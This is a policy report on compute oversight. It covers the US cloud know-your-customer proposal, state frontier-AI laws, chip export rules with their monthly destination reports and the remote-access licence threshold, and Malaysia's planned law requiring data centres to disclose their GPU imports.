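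A foreign company that trained its model on rented American chips would have fallen outside the quarterly reports. The companion proposal was meant to cover such companies through their cloud providers. It grew out of Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to address hackers who rented American servers, abandoned them after an attack and quickly rented others, sometimes through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities. Executive Order 14110 later extended the plan to AI training.

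The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", in which customers rent processing power or storage and run their own software on it. People who only use a chatbot don't rent infrastructure in this sense, so the proposal did not address where the public uses AI.

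Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, a know-your-customer check of the kind that banks carry out. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the regulation. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would collect:

- the customer's name and address and, for a company, the country under whose law it exists;
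- the places from which the customer would use the service;
- the beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it;
- the means of payment, email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer reached the account, with times.

Providers would verify the identity of foreign customers and owners but not of Americans, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Each year they would certify the programme to Commerce and describe their services and customer bases in foreign jurisdictions. That description, which did not have to include figures by country, is the closest the proposal came to country-by-country reporting on the cloud business.

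A separate duty required providers to report within 15 days if they knew a foreign customer was using their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the default under Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's definition. A foreign reseller would report to the American provider, which would have 30 days from the transaction to pass the report on.

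For example, if a Brazilian company rented chips in Ireland from an American provider for a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the report to Commerce would contain the company's name, owners and address in São Paulo, the place from which it requested the training, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would not have to include the country where the chips were located, which Order 14110 had required owners of clusters to report.

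The draft specified who reports when several companies share a site. In one of its examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines it keeps in a third company's building. The American company must report, but the building's owner does not have to.

Violations of the cloud proposal could have brought civil fines of up to $250,000 each, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A wilful violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Because that law deals with foreign threats, the cloud proposal covered only foreign customers, and the quarterly reports rested on a different statute.

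### Objections to the cloud proposal

Commerce had asked for comments in 2021, before it wrote the draft, and received 21 responses. Some commenters thought identity checks would be pointless because capable hackers would get around them. Most said the checks would be costly. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers based elsewhere, and that a rule covering the foreign subsidiaries of American providers would exceed the 2021 order.

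The department made several concessions. It let each provider design a programme to suit its size and risks, and dropped checks of national identity numbers, which it accepted would be unduly burdensome. It offered an exemption to providers that could show strong measures against abuse, but exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs. It also agreed that a foreign subsidiary was not a "US provider", which narrowed the proposal a good deal because the big cloud companies run much of their foreign business through subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resold its American parent's service might still have been covered as a foreign reseller.

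The 2024 draft met more opposition. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that it had "grave concerns" about harm to companies and to users who value data privacy. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, accepted the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers. But it argued that collecting and sharing customer data would create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. Both groups represent the industry that would have borne the costs, but the concern about competitiveness doesn't depend on who raises it, since foreign customers can choose providers that ask for less information.

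Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* treated identity checks and reports on AI training differently, which the industry groups did not. The two researchers, from Georgetown University's centre for security and technology, supported identity checks despite their limits, but advised Commerce to delay requiring training reports until allies had agreed to complementary rules. The distinction makes sense because American investigators can use the identity of someone renting a server even if no other country collects it. Reports on very large training runs lose much of their value if developers can move the next run to a provider in another country.

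### After the revocation

According to a note in the U.S. Code, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148. Three days later, another order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every rule, policy and other action agencies had taken under Order 14110.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed the main support for the proposed quarterly reports. The proposal had cited the order as the source of its thresholds and topics, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* listed the proposal as unfinished two months before the revocation. The Defense Production Act remained, so a later president could order a similar survey without asking Congress and could include the question about location from the start.

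Because the 2021 order on hackers survived, Commerce could still have finalized the cloud proposal's identity checks without the AI reports. AGORA's March 2025 copy still marked the whole draft as a proposal. The department has since addressed foreign renters through export licensing, in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

### The research proposals

Researchers had argued for checks by cloud providers before Commerce published its draft. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, described a gap in export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could rent one, and American cloud providers had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals because a provider can limit or cut off a customer's access at any time, while a seller cannot take back an exported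 chip. A ban would also push Chinese customers towards suppliers that the US government cannot see.

They proposed that the government set a threshold in total operations, tell providers which customers to report, build up staff in Commerce to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt it. Providers can apply such a threshold without reading customers' code because they already bill by the chip-hour. For example, DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same 16-bit peak speed as the H100, 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That gives a total of at most about 10²⁵ operations. Even if every chip had worked in 8 bits throughout, the total would have been about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold in Order 14110.

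Such a calculation works for a single provider, but a developer could split its work between several and stay under the threshold with each, so Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. They left inference out of their scheme. They also suggested that the scheme might cover technology companies that use their own chips, since a firm that is both developer and provider has no outside supplier to report on it.

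*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for compute providers. Besides protecting models from theft and keeping records, providers would verify what customers told the government and in some cases cut off those who broke the rules. The paper argues that regulators otherwise depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing reasons to hide unfavourable results. Airlines and banks already do similar work when they check identities and refuse some customers.

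Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much compute each job consumed, using data they mostly already have. A provider also knows which data centre ran each job. Combining these records would show how much compute went to training and to inference in each host country, a breakdown that no US proposal requested. Heim and colleagues also noted that providers cannot see what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Customers might also disguise one kind of job as another, and the methods for detecting this need more work.

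In their paper on governing AI through compute, Sastry and colleagues discussed requiring both cloud providers and developers to report large training runs. Officials could then compare the two reports on the same run, much as a tax office compares what an employer and an employee declare.

Foreign governments may object to American companies reporting on their citizens and firms to Washington. Another proposal would route the report through the allied government where the customer is based. If a German company trained a large model with an American provider, the provider would report the run to a German authority. Germany would then share agreed information with the United States and receive the same kind of information in return. The German company would deal with its own regulator under German privacy law. This arrangement resembles the exchange of tax reports. Allies would need to set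 up authorities and agree on thresholds, and the proposal would not cover customers in countries with which Washington does not want to share information.

### Privacy, trade secrets and pooled data

Heim and colleagues, like Sastry and colleagues, want these reports but worry about confidential data. They call protecting this data while reducing risk a critical challenge. They add that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign governments, and that countries that cooperate must deal with data centres spread across many legal systems.

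Egan and Heim were less concerned about privacy, writing that a scheme based on usage data involves no privacy trade-off because the provider already has the data. That is true of collection, but ITIF's comment is concerned with what happens once the data leave the provider. If ten cloud companies each report their customers' compute use to one office, that office holds a record of who is training what, when and on how many chips, and a thief could get all of it by breaching that office alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the information from the quarterly reports as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

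Reporting only yearly totals for each country would reduce the danger, because a total reveals less about a developer's next model than a notice sent six months before training starts, and it would not identify customers. However, a regulator could not use the totals to investigate a particular training run.

### California, New York and Illinois

With no federal requirement in place, states have acted on their own, using the same training threshold as the revoked order. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training of the same model. The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

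These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, supported languages and their assessment of its risks. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. They must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used for a model or where the chips are. The list of languages is the only indication of where people might use the model, and a model that supports Portuguese could have users in Brazil, Portugal or Angola.

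New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since its 2026 amendments, it closely follows California's law but gives developers less time, 72 hours, to report safety incidents. Large developers must also register with the state, but registration identifies the company without listing its computing sites.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state measure for developers of the most capable models, after those in California and New York. It is less clear whether its duties go beyond theirs, and a developer with chips in several countries would need to check the enacted text for any requirement to report compute. In California and New York, a developer has to work out whether it has passed 10²⁶ operations to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to report the total.

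## US chip export rules and their reports on destination countries

Export controls have produced the closest existing equivalent to country-by-country compute reporting. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep advanced chips away from China, so it needs to know where they go. Its November 2026 rule requires exporters to file monthly reports on some shipments to five countries. A January 2025 rule would have limited how much of a company's computing power could be located in each country, but the bureau never enforced it.

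### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the earlier rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the rule, every advanced chip or model held abroad added to the risk of theft, and Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without restrictions. But American developers might need large clusters abroad to serve customers there. The rule therefore required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but made licences easy to get or unnecessary for the buyers and places that officials trusted.

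Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and the United Kingdom, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries faced caps on the chips they could buy. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips. A customer in a capped country could buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence. Larger orders counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027.

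Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps by obtaining universal validated end user status, which limited where they could place their own compute, measured in aggregate TPP. They could place no more than 25% of it outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. Companies headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their compute there.

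An American company that owned 2 million H100s would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States and could have put up to 140,000 in India. To put 150,000 in India, it would first have needed about 2.14 million worldwide (150,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 2,143,000).

To prove that it was under the 7% limit, a company would have had to count its chips in each country and worldwide. The worldwide count included chips in the United States, which export officials do not normally see because they have not been exported. The limits would have forced the largest owners of AI chips to compile something close to a country-by-country table of capacity, covering where the chips were but not who used them or for what.

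No company ever had to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, and industry and allied governments protested before then. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security instructed its enforcement officials accordingly and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal took another eighteen months.

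A January 2026 licensing policy, published in the Federal Register, limits a seller's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. A chipmaker that sold 600,000 units in the United States could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. To apply the limit, the seller needs only its US total and its combined total for China and Macau, both of which are in its order records.

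### Renting more than 12 million TPP

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries for a company based in China, but the wording did not clearly cover rentals. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China.

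The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, targets this business. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that unusual statement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

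A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. As in the abandoned cloud proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case.

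The bureau did not convert the threshold into machines, but the division is easy:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer Chinese companies up to 757 H100s without triggering the licence requirement. The limit is lower for newer equipment. Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet with 72 chips, is rated at about 2,592,000 TPP, so a data centre can offer at most four without a licence.

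WilmerHale calls this level notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much every year without a licence. It is also far below what the largest training runs need. At their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But that many chips can still train a capable model. DeepSeek could have completed the chip-hours it reported for V3 in about 153 days with 758 of its H800s. If the aim is to stop Chinese developers from training models like V3 on rented chips, a much higher threshold would not have worked.

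A provider can't stay under the threshold by splitting chips between buildings, because the bureau adds up access across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a provider offers one Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia as a pooled service, the total is 12.7 million TPP. This total works for licensing but not as a national statistic, because it combines chips in two countries.

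Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not clearly settle whether a provider must combine the computing power rented by separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same building, each would have access to about 6.3 million TPP, and together they would have 12.7 million. An official comparing two providers' figures would need to know whether the rule requires them to be combined.

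The restriction also applies after delivery. Suppose a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the banks as customers two years later and rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company. The chips have not moved, but the bureau treats the change of customer as a transfer within the country, and the data centre operator needs a licence for it. Anyone who ships such chips without a licence must now warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

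Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to such companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads the rule to mean that an application still pending on that date will not be enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the same 12 million TPP.

### The older control and its 50 percent test

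The bureau also reinterpreted the 2023 control. In its view, an exporter was already sending chips "for" a Chinese company if that company would be the data centre's main remote user. The bureau defines a main user as one with "greater than 50 percent of total compute", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The two controls apply to different data centres. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small centre, it has 4.7 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but the older control applies because it uses 60% of the centre's compute. If it rents 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large centre, its share is 5%, but the new control applies because it has 15.8 million TPP. A data centre operator therefore has to know both the total compute that Chinese customers can use and each customer's share of the centre's compute.

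The bureau presents this as what the 2023 wording always meant, so companies that thought their rentals were legal may have been breaking the rules for three years. It advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's claims about past rentals as significant but contestable. The bureau had added to the confusion in 2025 by dropping the Diffusion Rule without a clear replacement.

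### Customer checks two layers deep

To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre it supplies checks its own customers, and be able to give that information to the bureau. The checks must cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, so that a Chinese company cannot rent the chips through a firm it has recently spun off.

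A server distributor that sells to a data centre in Brazil, for example, would ask the operator how it screens its tenants and whether anyone in China controls any of them. If the operator will not or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the distributor knew about a forbidden use, unless the distributor resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that wants chips therefore has a strong reason to collect its tenants' ownership records.

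The bureau also counts compute that a data centre provides to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer is training or helping to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplying models to one. An operator that rents chips to a Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners may therefore still have to ask who buys the developer's models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to rewrite contracts to get this information.

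This is the only part of the rule that concerns deployment. It requires companies to find out whether a developer supplies models to customers in particular countries, but nobody has to count those customers or measure how much they use the models. Sellers and data centres keep the results on file until an official asks for them.

### Whether the agency may regulate computing services

For most of the past two decades, the bureau held that renting out computing power was outside its authority. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, reports that the bureau took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not send the user any goods, software or technology, so nothing has been exported.

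The bureau had also supported a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would give it the authority explicitly by adding remote access to the export control statute. The bill passed the House of Representatives but has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it is enacted first. WilmerHale argues that by asking for the bill, the bureau appeared to concede that it needed new legislation to have that authority.

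The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It has long required licences for goods that an exporter knows will serve a forbidden purpose, and formally it is still licensing chips. Shipping 5,000 H100s to a data centre that the seller knows will serve a Chinese company is an export, and intended use is a common reason to refuse a licence.

The argument is weaker for a data centre that already has its chips. When the Thai operator switches from banks to a Chinese company, no chip crosses a border or changes hands. To cover the operator, the bureau has to call a change of customer a "transfer", which comes close to regulating the service it used to say it could not regulate. WilmerHale also note that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licences due in February would lift. A court could reasonably accept the rule for sellers but reject it for operators.

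### Licences for five countries, and the United Arab Emirates

The second part of the rule depends on the destination alone. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. The bureau considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. When reviewing an application, officials consider how far the country cooperates with them and how well it enforces its own export controls. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

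The licence requirement does not apply to chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centres in Malaysia without a licence if its supplier files a monthly report.

A shipment to the United Arab Emirates needs a licence unless everyone involved is on a list of preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. This exception is narrower than the one for the five countries, since US headquarters alone would not be enough. The official summary of the rule names only those five. Figures on chips in the Emirates would therefore come mostly from licence applications and any conditions the bureau attaches to its approvals, and would not appear in the monthly reports.

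### The monthly reports

A new section of the export regulations, 743.10, requires reports from whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from a third country, or transfers them within one of the five countries. The American company that receives them does not file. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so the first ones, covering the end of November 2026, were due on 1 December.

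National Law Review lists what a report must contain. The table's example is an invented shipment of ten GB200 racks from a Taiwanese server maker to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Parties to the transaction | The server maker and the Malaysian subsidiary |
| Their ultimate parents | The server maker's parent in Taiwan; the cloud company's parent in the United States |
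| Ultimate destination | Malaysia |
| Any additional end users | None |
| Classification on the control list, to the level of the paragraph | 4A090.a, for servers that contain the most advanced chips |
| Product name and stock code | GB200 rack, with the seller's code |
| TPP | 2,592,000 for each rack |
| Quantity | 10 |
| Date of the transaction | 14 January 2027 |

This report would be due on 1 February 2027. Multiplying TPP by quantity gives 25.9 million, equivalent to about 1,640 H100s. An official could add up a year of such reports by country and by parent company to learn how much new capacity American companies had received in Malaysia or Brazil. A country-by-country compute report would need the host country, the headquarters country and a common unit, and no earlier US rule in force had required all three together.

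Filing the report also takes less judgment than filing a tax report. The seller knows what it sold, and the TPP comes from the manufacturer's specifications. No one has to decide how to divide an activity between countries, because a shipment has one destination.

The Commerce Department has required similar reports before. Another section in the same part of the regulations, eCFR's *High performance computers*, requires exporters to report after shipping certain powerful computers to a listed group of countries. The monthly reports cover physical shipments, which the bureau clearly may regulate, so they would probably remain valid even if a court ruled that the bureau cannot regulate rentals.

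### The report on recommender systems

The rule requires one other report, which comes closer to describing what the chips do. The 12 million TPP control does not apply when a Chinese company uses the compute only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks, filters or suggests products or content to users. For example, a Chinese shopping company can rent thousands of chips in Singapore to choose which shoes to show each visitor, but it loses the exemption if the same system also writes product descriptions, because that generates new content.

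According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone who relies on the exemption has to tell the bureau the Chinese company's name, the aggregate TPP it can use and the checks the provider carried out. Because the exemption requires the compute to be used for only one purpose, each report links an amount of capacity to one kind of use by one named customer, which the monthly reports do not do.

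Legal 500's list of the report's contents does not include the location of the chips. The bureau could presumably find it from the provider's address or by asking, but a provider with linked sites in three countries could report one total for all of them. This report is also more vulnerable to legal challenge than the monthly ones, because it is a condition of an exemption from the control on rented compute. If a court struck down that control, providers would have no reason to file.

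### Chips and activities outside the reports

The United States itself is by far the largest gap, because most AI chips are there. Export rules apply only to goods that leave the country, so an American developer with 500,000 chips in Texas reports nothing about them. The licence requirement is limited in the same way, and according to National Law Review, its terms do not cover a Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre in the United States.

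Outside the United States, the monthly reports cover only chips for American-headquartered users in five countries. If an American cloud company equips a data centre in Ireland or Japan, its supplier does not have to file a report under section 743.10. If a Malaysian company buys chips for use in Malaysia, the supplier needs a licence, and the bureau learns about the order from the application. But a licence does not show that the chips have arrived, as with the unshipped orders for China.

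Even for American companies in the five countries, adding up the reports does not give the number of chips in use. The reports omit chips installed before 19 November 2026, and chips that fail or go into storage stay in the total unless someone subtracts them. A company that moves machines from Malaysia to Thailand might have to report the new destination, but an official would have to match the two shipments to avoid counting the machines twice.

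The reports also give no figures for training or public deployment, such as FLOP or tokens. If two American companies each received 10,000 identical chips in Brazil, one to train a model and the other to answer requests from users across South America, their suppliers would file the same TPP and quantity. The reports may not name the developer either. If a cloud company receives the chips and rents them to a developer, the cloud company is the recipient, and it is uncertain whether the developer would count as an additional end user.

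The bureau could close some of these gaps by adding countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also mention President Trump's recent remarks about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow. A limit on the foreign share of a company's compute would bring back the Diffusion Rule's calculation, including the figures for US sites.

Host governments do not automatically receive these reports. On 1 December 2026, the day the first reports were due, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that his government did not know who was importing the chips and had asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

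## Malaysia's planned disclosure law for data centres

Malaysia hosts a large and growing number of advanced AI chips but makes none. Its government wants a law that would require data centres to disclose how many they bring in. Until Parliament passes one, ministers depend on the United States, Nvidia and server assemblers for information about the machines in Malaysia.

### The announcement of 12 November 2026

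Malaysia's planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). The government also wants to know who operates each data centre, which large cloud companies are behind it, and where it is. Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, described the plan at an event in Kuala Lumpur. By then, the government had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

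Malaysia would learn a good deal from these items about its role as a host country, but nothing about what the chips do or where the people using the models live. The number of chips would also be a poor measure of capacity unless data centres reported the type as well. By the US rating, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack has more than twice the TPP of an H100. Two data centres that each imported 1,000 chips could report the same figure even though one had more than double the computing power of the other.

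Johari wanted the figures mainly to make sure that chips under US restrictions stay in Malaysia. He said some companies had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. But six days later he said he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had traded the chips, and that investigators would check shipping manifests with the customs department (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

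The minister then narrowed the plan, telling The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in a written reply that data centres would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that used chips designed and made in China at a site in Johor, the state with the most data centres, would probably have nothing to declare. If the law uses "GPU" in its literal sense, it might also exclude the chips that Google designs for itself, which are not GPUs.

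The narrower duty suits the immediate purpose, since the US government is not concerned with where Chinese-made chips go. But it would make the figures less useful as national statistics, because the US would in effect decide which chips Malaysia counts. The total could fall if the US relaxed a control, even if no chips left the country.

Malaysian officials have also described the chips differently from the US rule. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin said the government had directed operators using chips "of five nanometres and below" to follow the US rule. Five nanometres describes the manufacturing process, while the US rule is based on computing performance. Phone processors can also be made with a five-nanometre process, so a Malaysian law would need to adopt the American definition or include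 its own list of models.

### Why the ministry had no data on Chinese customers

In the same written reply, Johari said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. It therefore could not tell how many Malaysian sites would need an American licence under the November 2026 rule.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Star that the gap was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. A legal duty to disclose would solve the first problem and probably the second, because such agreements commonly allow disclosures required by law.

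Colocation is harder to deal with. Tan pointed out that an operator who provides only the building, power and cooling may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Suppose a Singaporean company rents a hall in Johor, installs 2,000 GPUs and rents them by the hour to a developer in Shanghai. The landlord's records show a Singaporean tenant and an electricity bill. Only the tenant knows about the developer, and even the tenant may not know the final user if the developer resells some of the capacity.

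The ministry described Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, as a data centre tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. The United States put Speedmatrix, Megaspeed and five related companies on its trade blacklist on 24 November, citing a significant risk that they were diverting advanced hardware. Megaspeed denies breaking US rules.

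A law that required operators to report only the chips they import themselves would miss a tenant like Speedmatrix. To cover such tenants, the law would have to make them report directly or make the operator collect their figures as a condition of the lease. The second option is easier to enforce, because a tenant can leave the country, while the operator has a building there. Either way, a report on chips would still need a separate question about the tenant's customers.

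The ministry's lack of data also weakens official reassurances. Amir Hamzah Azizan, the second finance minister, said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the very large cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves. This may well be true of those companies, whose names are public, but it is little evidence about the smaller tenants who worry Washington.

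### The export permit rule of July 2025

Malaysia's existing rule on AI chips applies when they leave the country. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry issued a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, 2025). Anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin, or moves them through Malaysia to another country, needs a permit.

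The Jakarta Post dates the rule to "July last year", meaning 2025. A version of the same article in The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), gives July 2026, which must be a mistake because the law firm published its note on 14 August 2025.

The date matters because a server rack holding 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said on 30 November 2026 that it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. The permit rule was already in force by then, so it would have applied if the customer sent the rack on from Malaysia. Gigabyte said it had obtained the necessary export permits and signed agreements against diversion, and it has asked the customer for an explanation.

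The rule is less certain to support a prosecution. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, Section 12 lets the ministry control goods outside its normal list if it knows or reasonably believes that they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. A company that resold chips to a commercial data centre in Shanghai might argue that the section does not apply. The Rakyat Post writes that Malaysia has no specific laws against physically re-exporting chips, and in November the Digital Ministry was still studying whether it could use existing law.

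The directive does not mention imports, so it gave the ministry no list of buyers. A permit system also misses smugglers, because it records only the exporters who apply.

### The request to Washington

Johari told parliament on 1 December 2026 that he had requested a list of importers, arguing that officials could not enforce the American restrictions without one, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. The government and its customs officers want the names so they can create records and check whether the equipment later leaves the country, according to The Straits Times. On 30 November, Johari had also urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share the results of its know-your-customer checks.

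Customs officers see a declaration when a server arrives, but the international customs heading for data-processing machines covers laptops as well as AI servers. This may be part of the reason they could not simply search their own files.

In March 2025, the previous trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules on data centres. By June, the task force was concentrating on the industry's growth and had no specific mandate for export controls, according to *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, 2025). The trade ministry's position then was that it did not regulate servers.

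Each side has information that the other needs. Sellers know the buyer, the model and the serial numbers, which is how Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack. Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security has also received licence applications and monthly reports on new shipments to Malaysia, but it would have to ask the companies about older chips. Malaysia can send an inspector to a data centre, and Johari offered on 12 November to confirm the chips' locations to American officials if they ask.

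Tax offices send each other country-by-country reports by fixed dates, and local filing is the fallback if the exchange fails. Malaysia and the United States appear to have no comparable agreement for chips. On 18 November, two days after Washington announced its rule, Johari said his government had received nothing official and knew only what it had read in the media. The disclosure law would work rather like local filing, by letting the host country collect figures it does not otherwise receive.

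Even a full list from Washington would name only the buyers of American chips at the time of sale, so Malaysia would still have to find out who rents them. The two governments might also disagree about how to use the list. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing and producing chips there.

### Checking chip imports against electricity use

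An official who has both of the planned disclosures can check one against the other. Suppose a data centre declares 4,000 GPUs and each needs 1.5 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the server and the cooling. The site should draw about 6 megawatts when busy. If the meter shows 1 megawatt for months, most of the chips are idle, in storage or somewhere else, and the official has a reason to visit.

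The government can probably get the electricity figures already. A law in force since January 2025 lets the Energy Commission regulate anyone who uses more than 6,000 megawatt-hours a year, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators. That is a constant load of under 0.7 megawatts, so the law covers most data centres.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that the idea has merit, but that a chip's power draw varies in practice and the plan lacks physical audits. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the magazine considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its electricity use alone.

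One reason is that data centres also contain ordinary servers. ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute, puts the power draw of a traditional rack at 5 to 10 kilowatts and that of an AI rack at 60 or more. If 3,000 of the 4,000 GPUs in the example left for China, they would free 4.5 megawatts. Adding 450 ordinary racks at 10 kilowatts each would use all of it, and the meter would still show 6 megawatts.

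The type of chip is just as hard to infer from electricity use. Newer chips generally do more work per kilowatt, so a site could multiply its computing power by replacing its machines, without drawing more electricity. Electricity figures would not reveal small diversions of chips either. If the rack found in Shanghai drew 120 kilowatts, removing it from a 50-megawatt data centre would reduce the load by about 0.24%, far less than the load normally varies from day to day.

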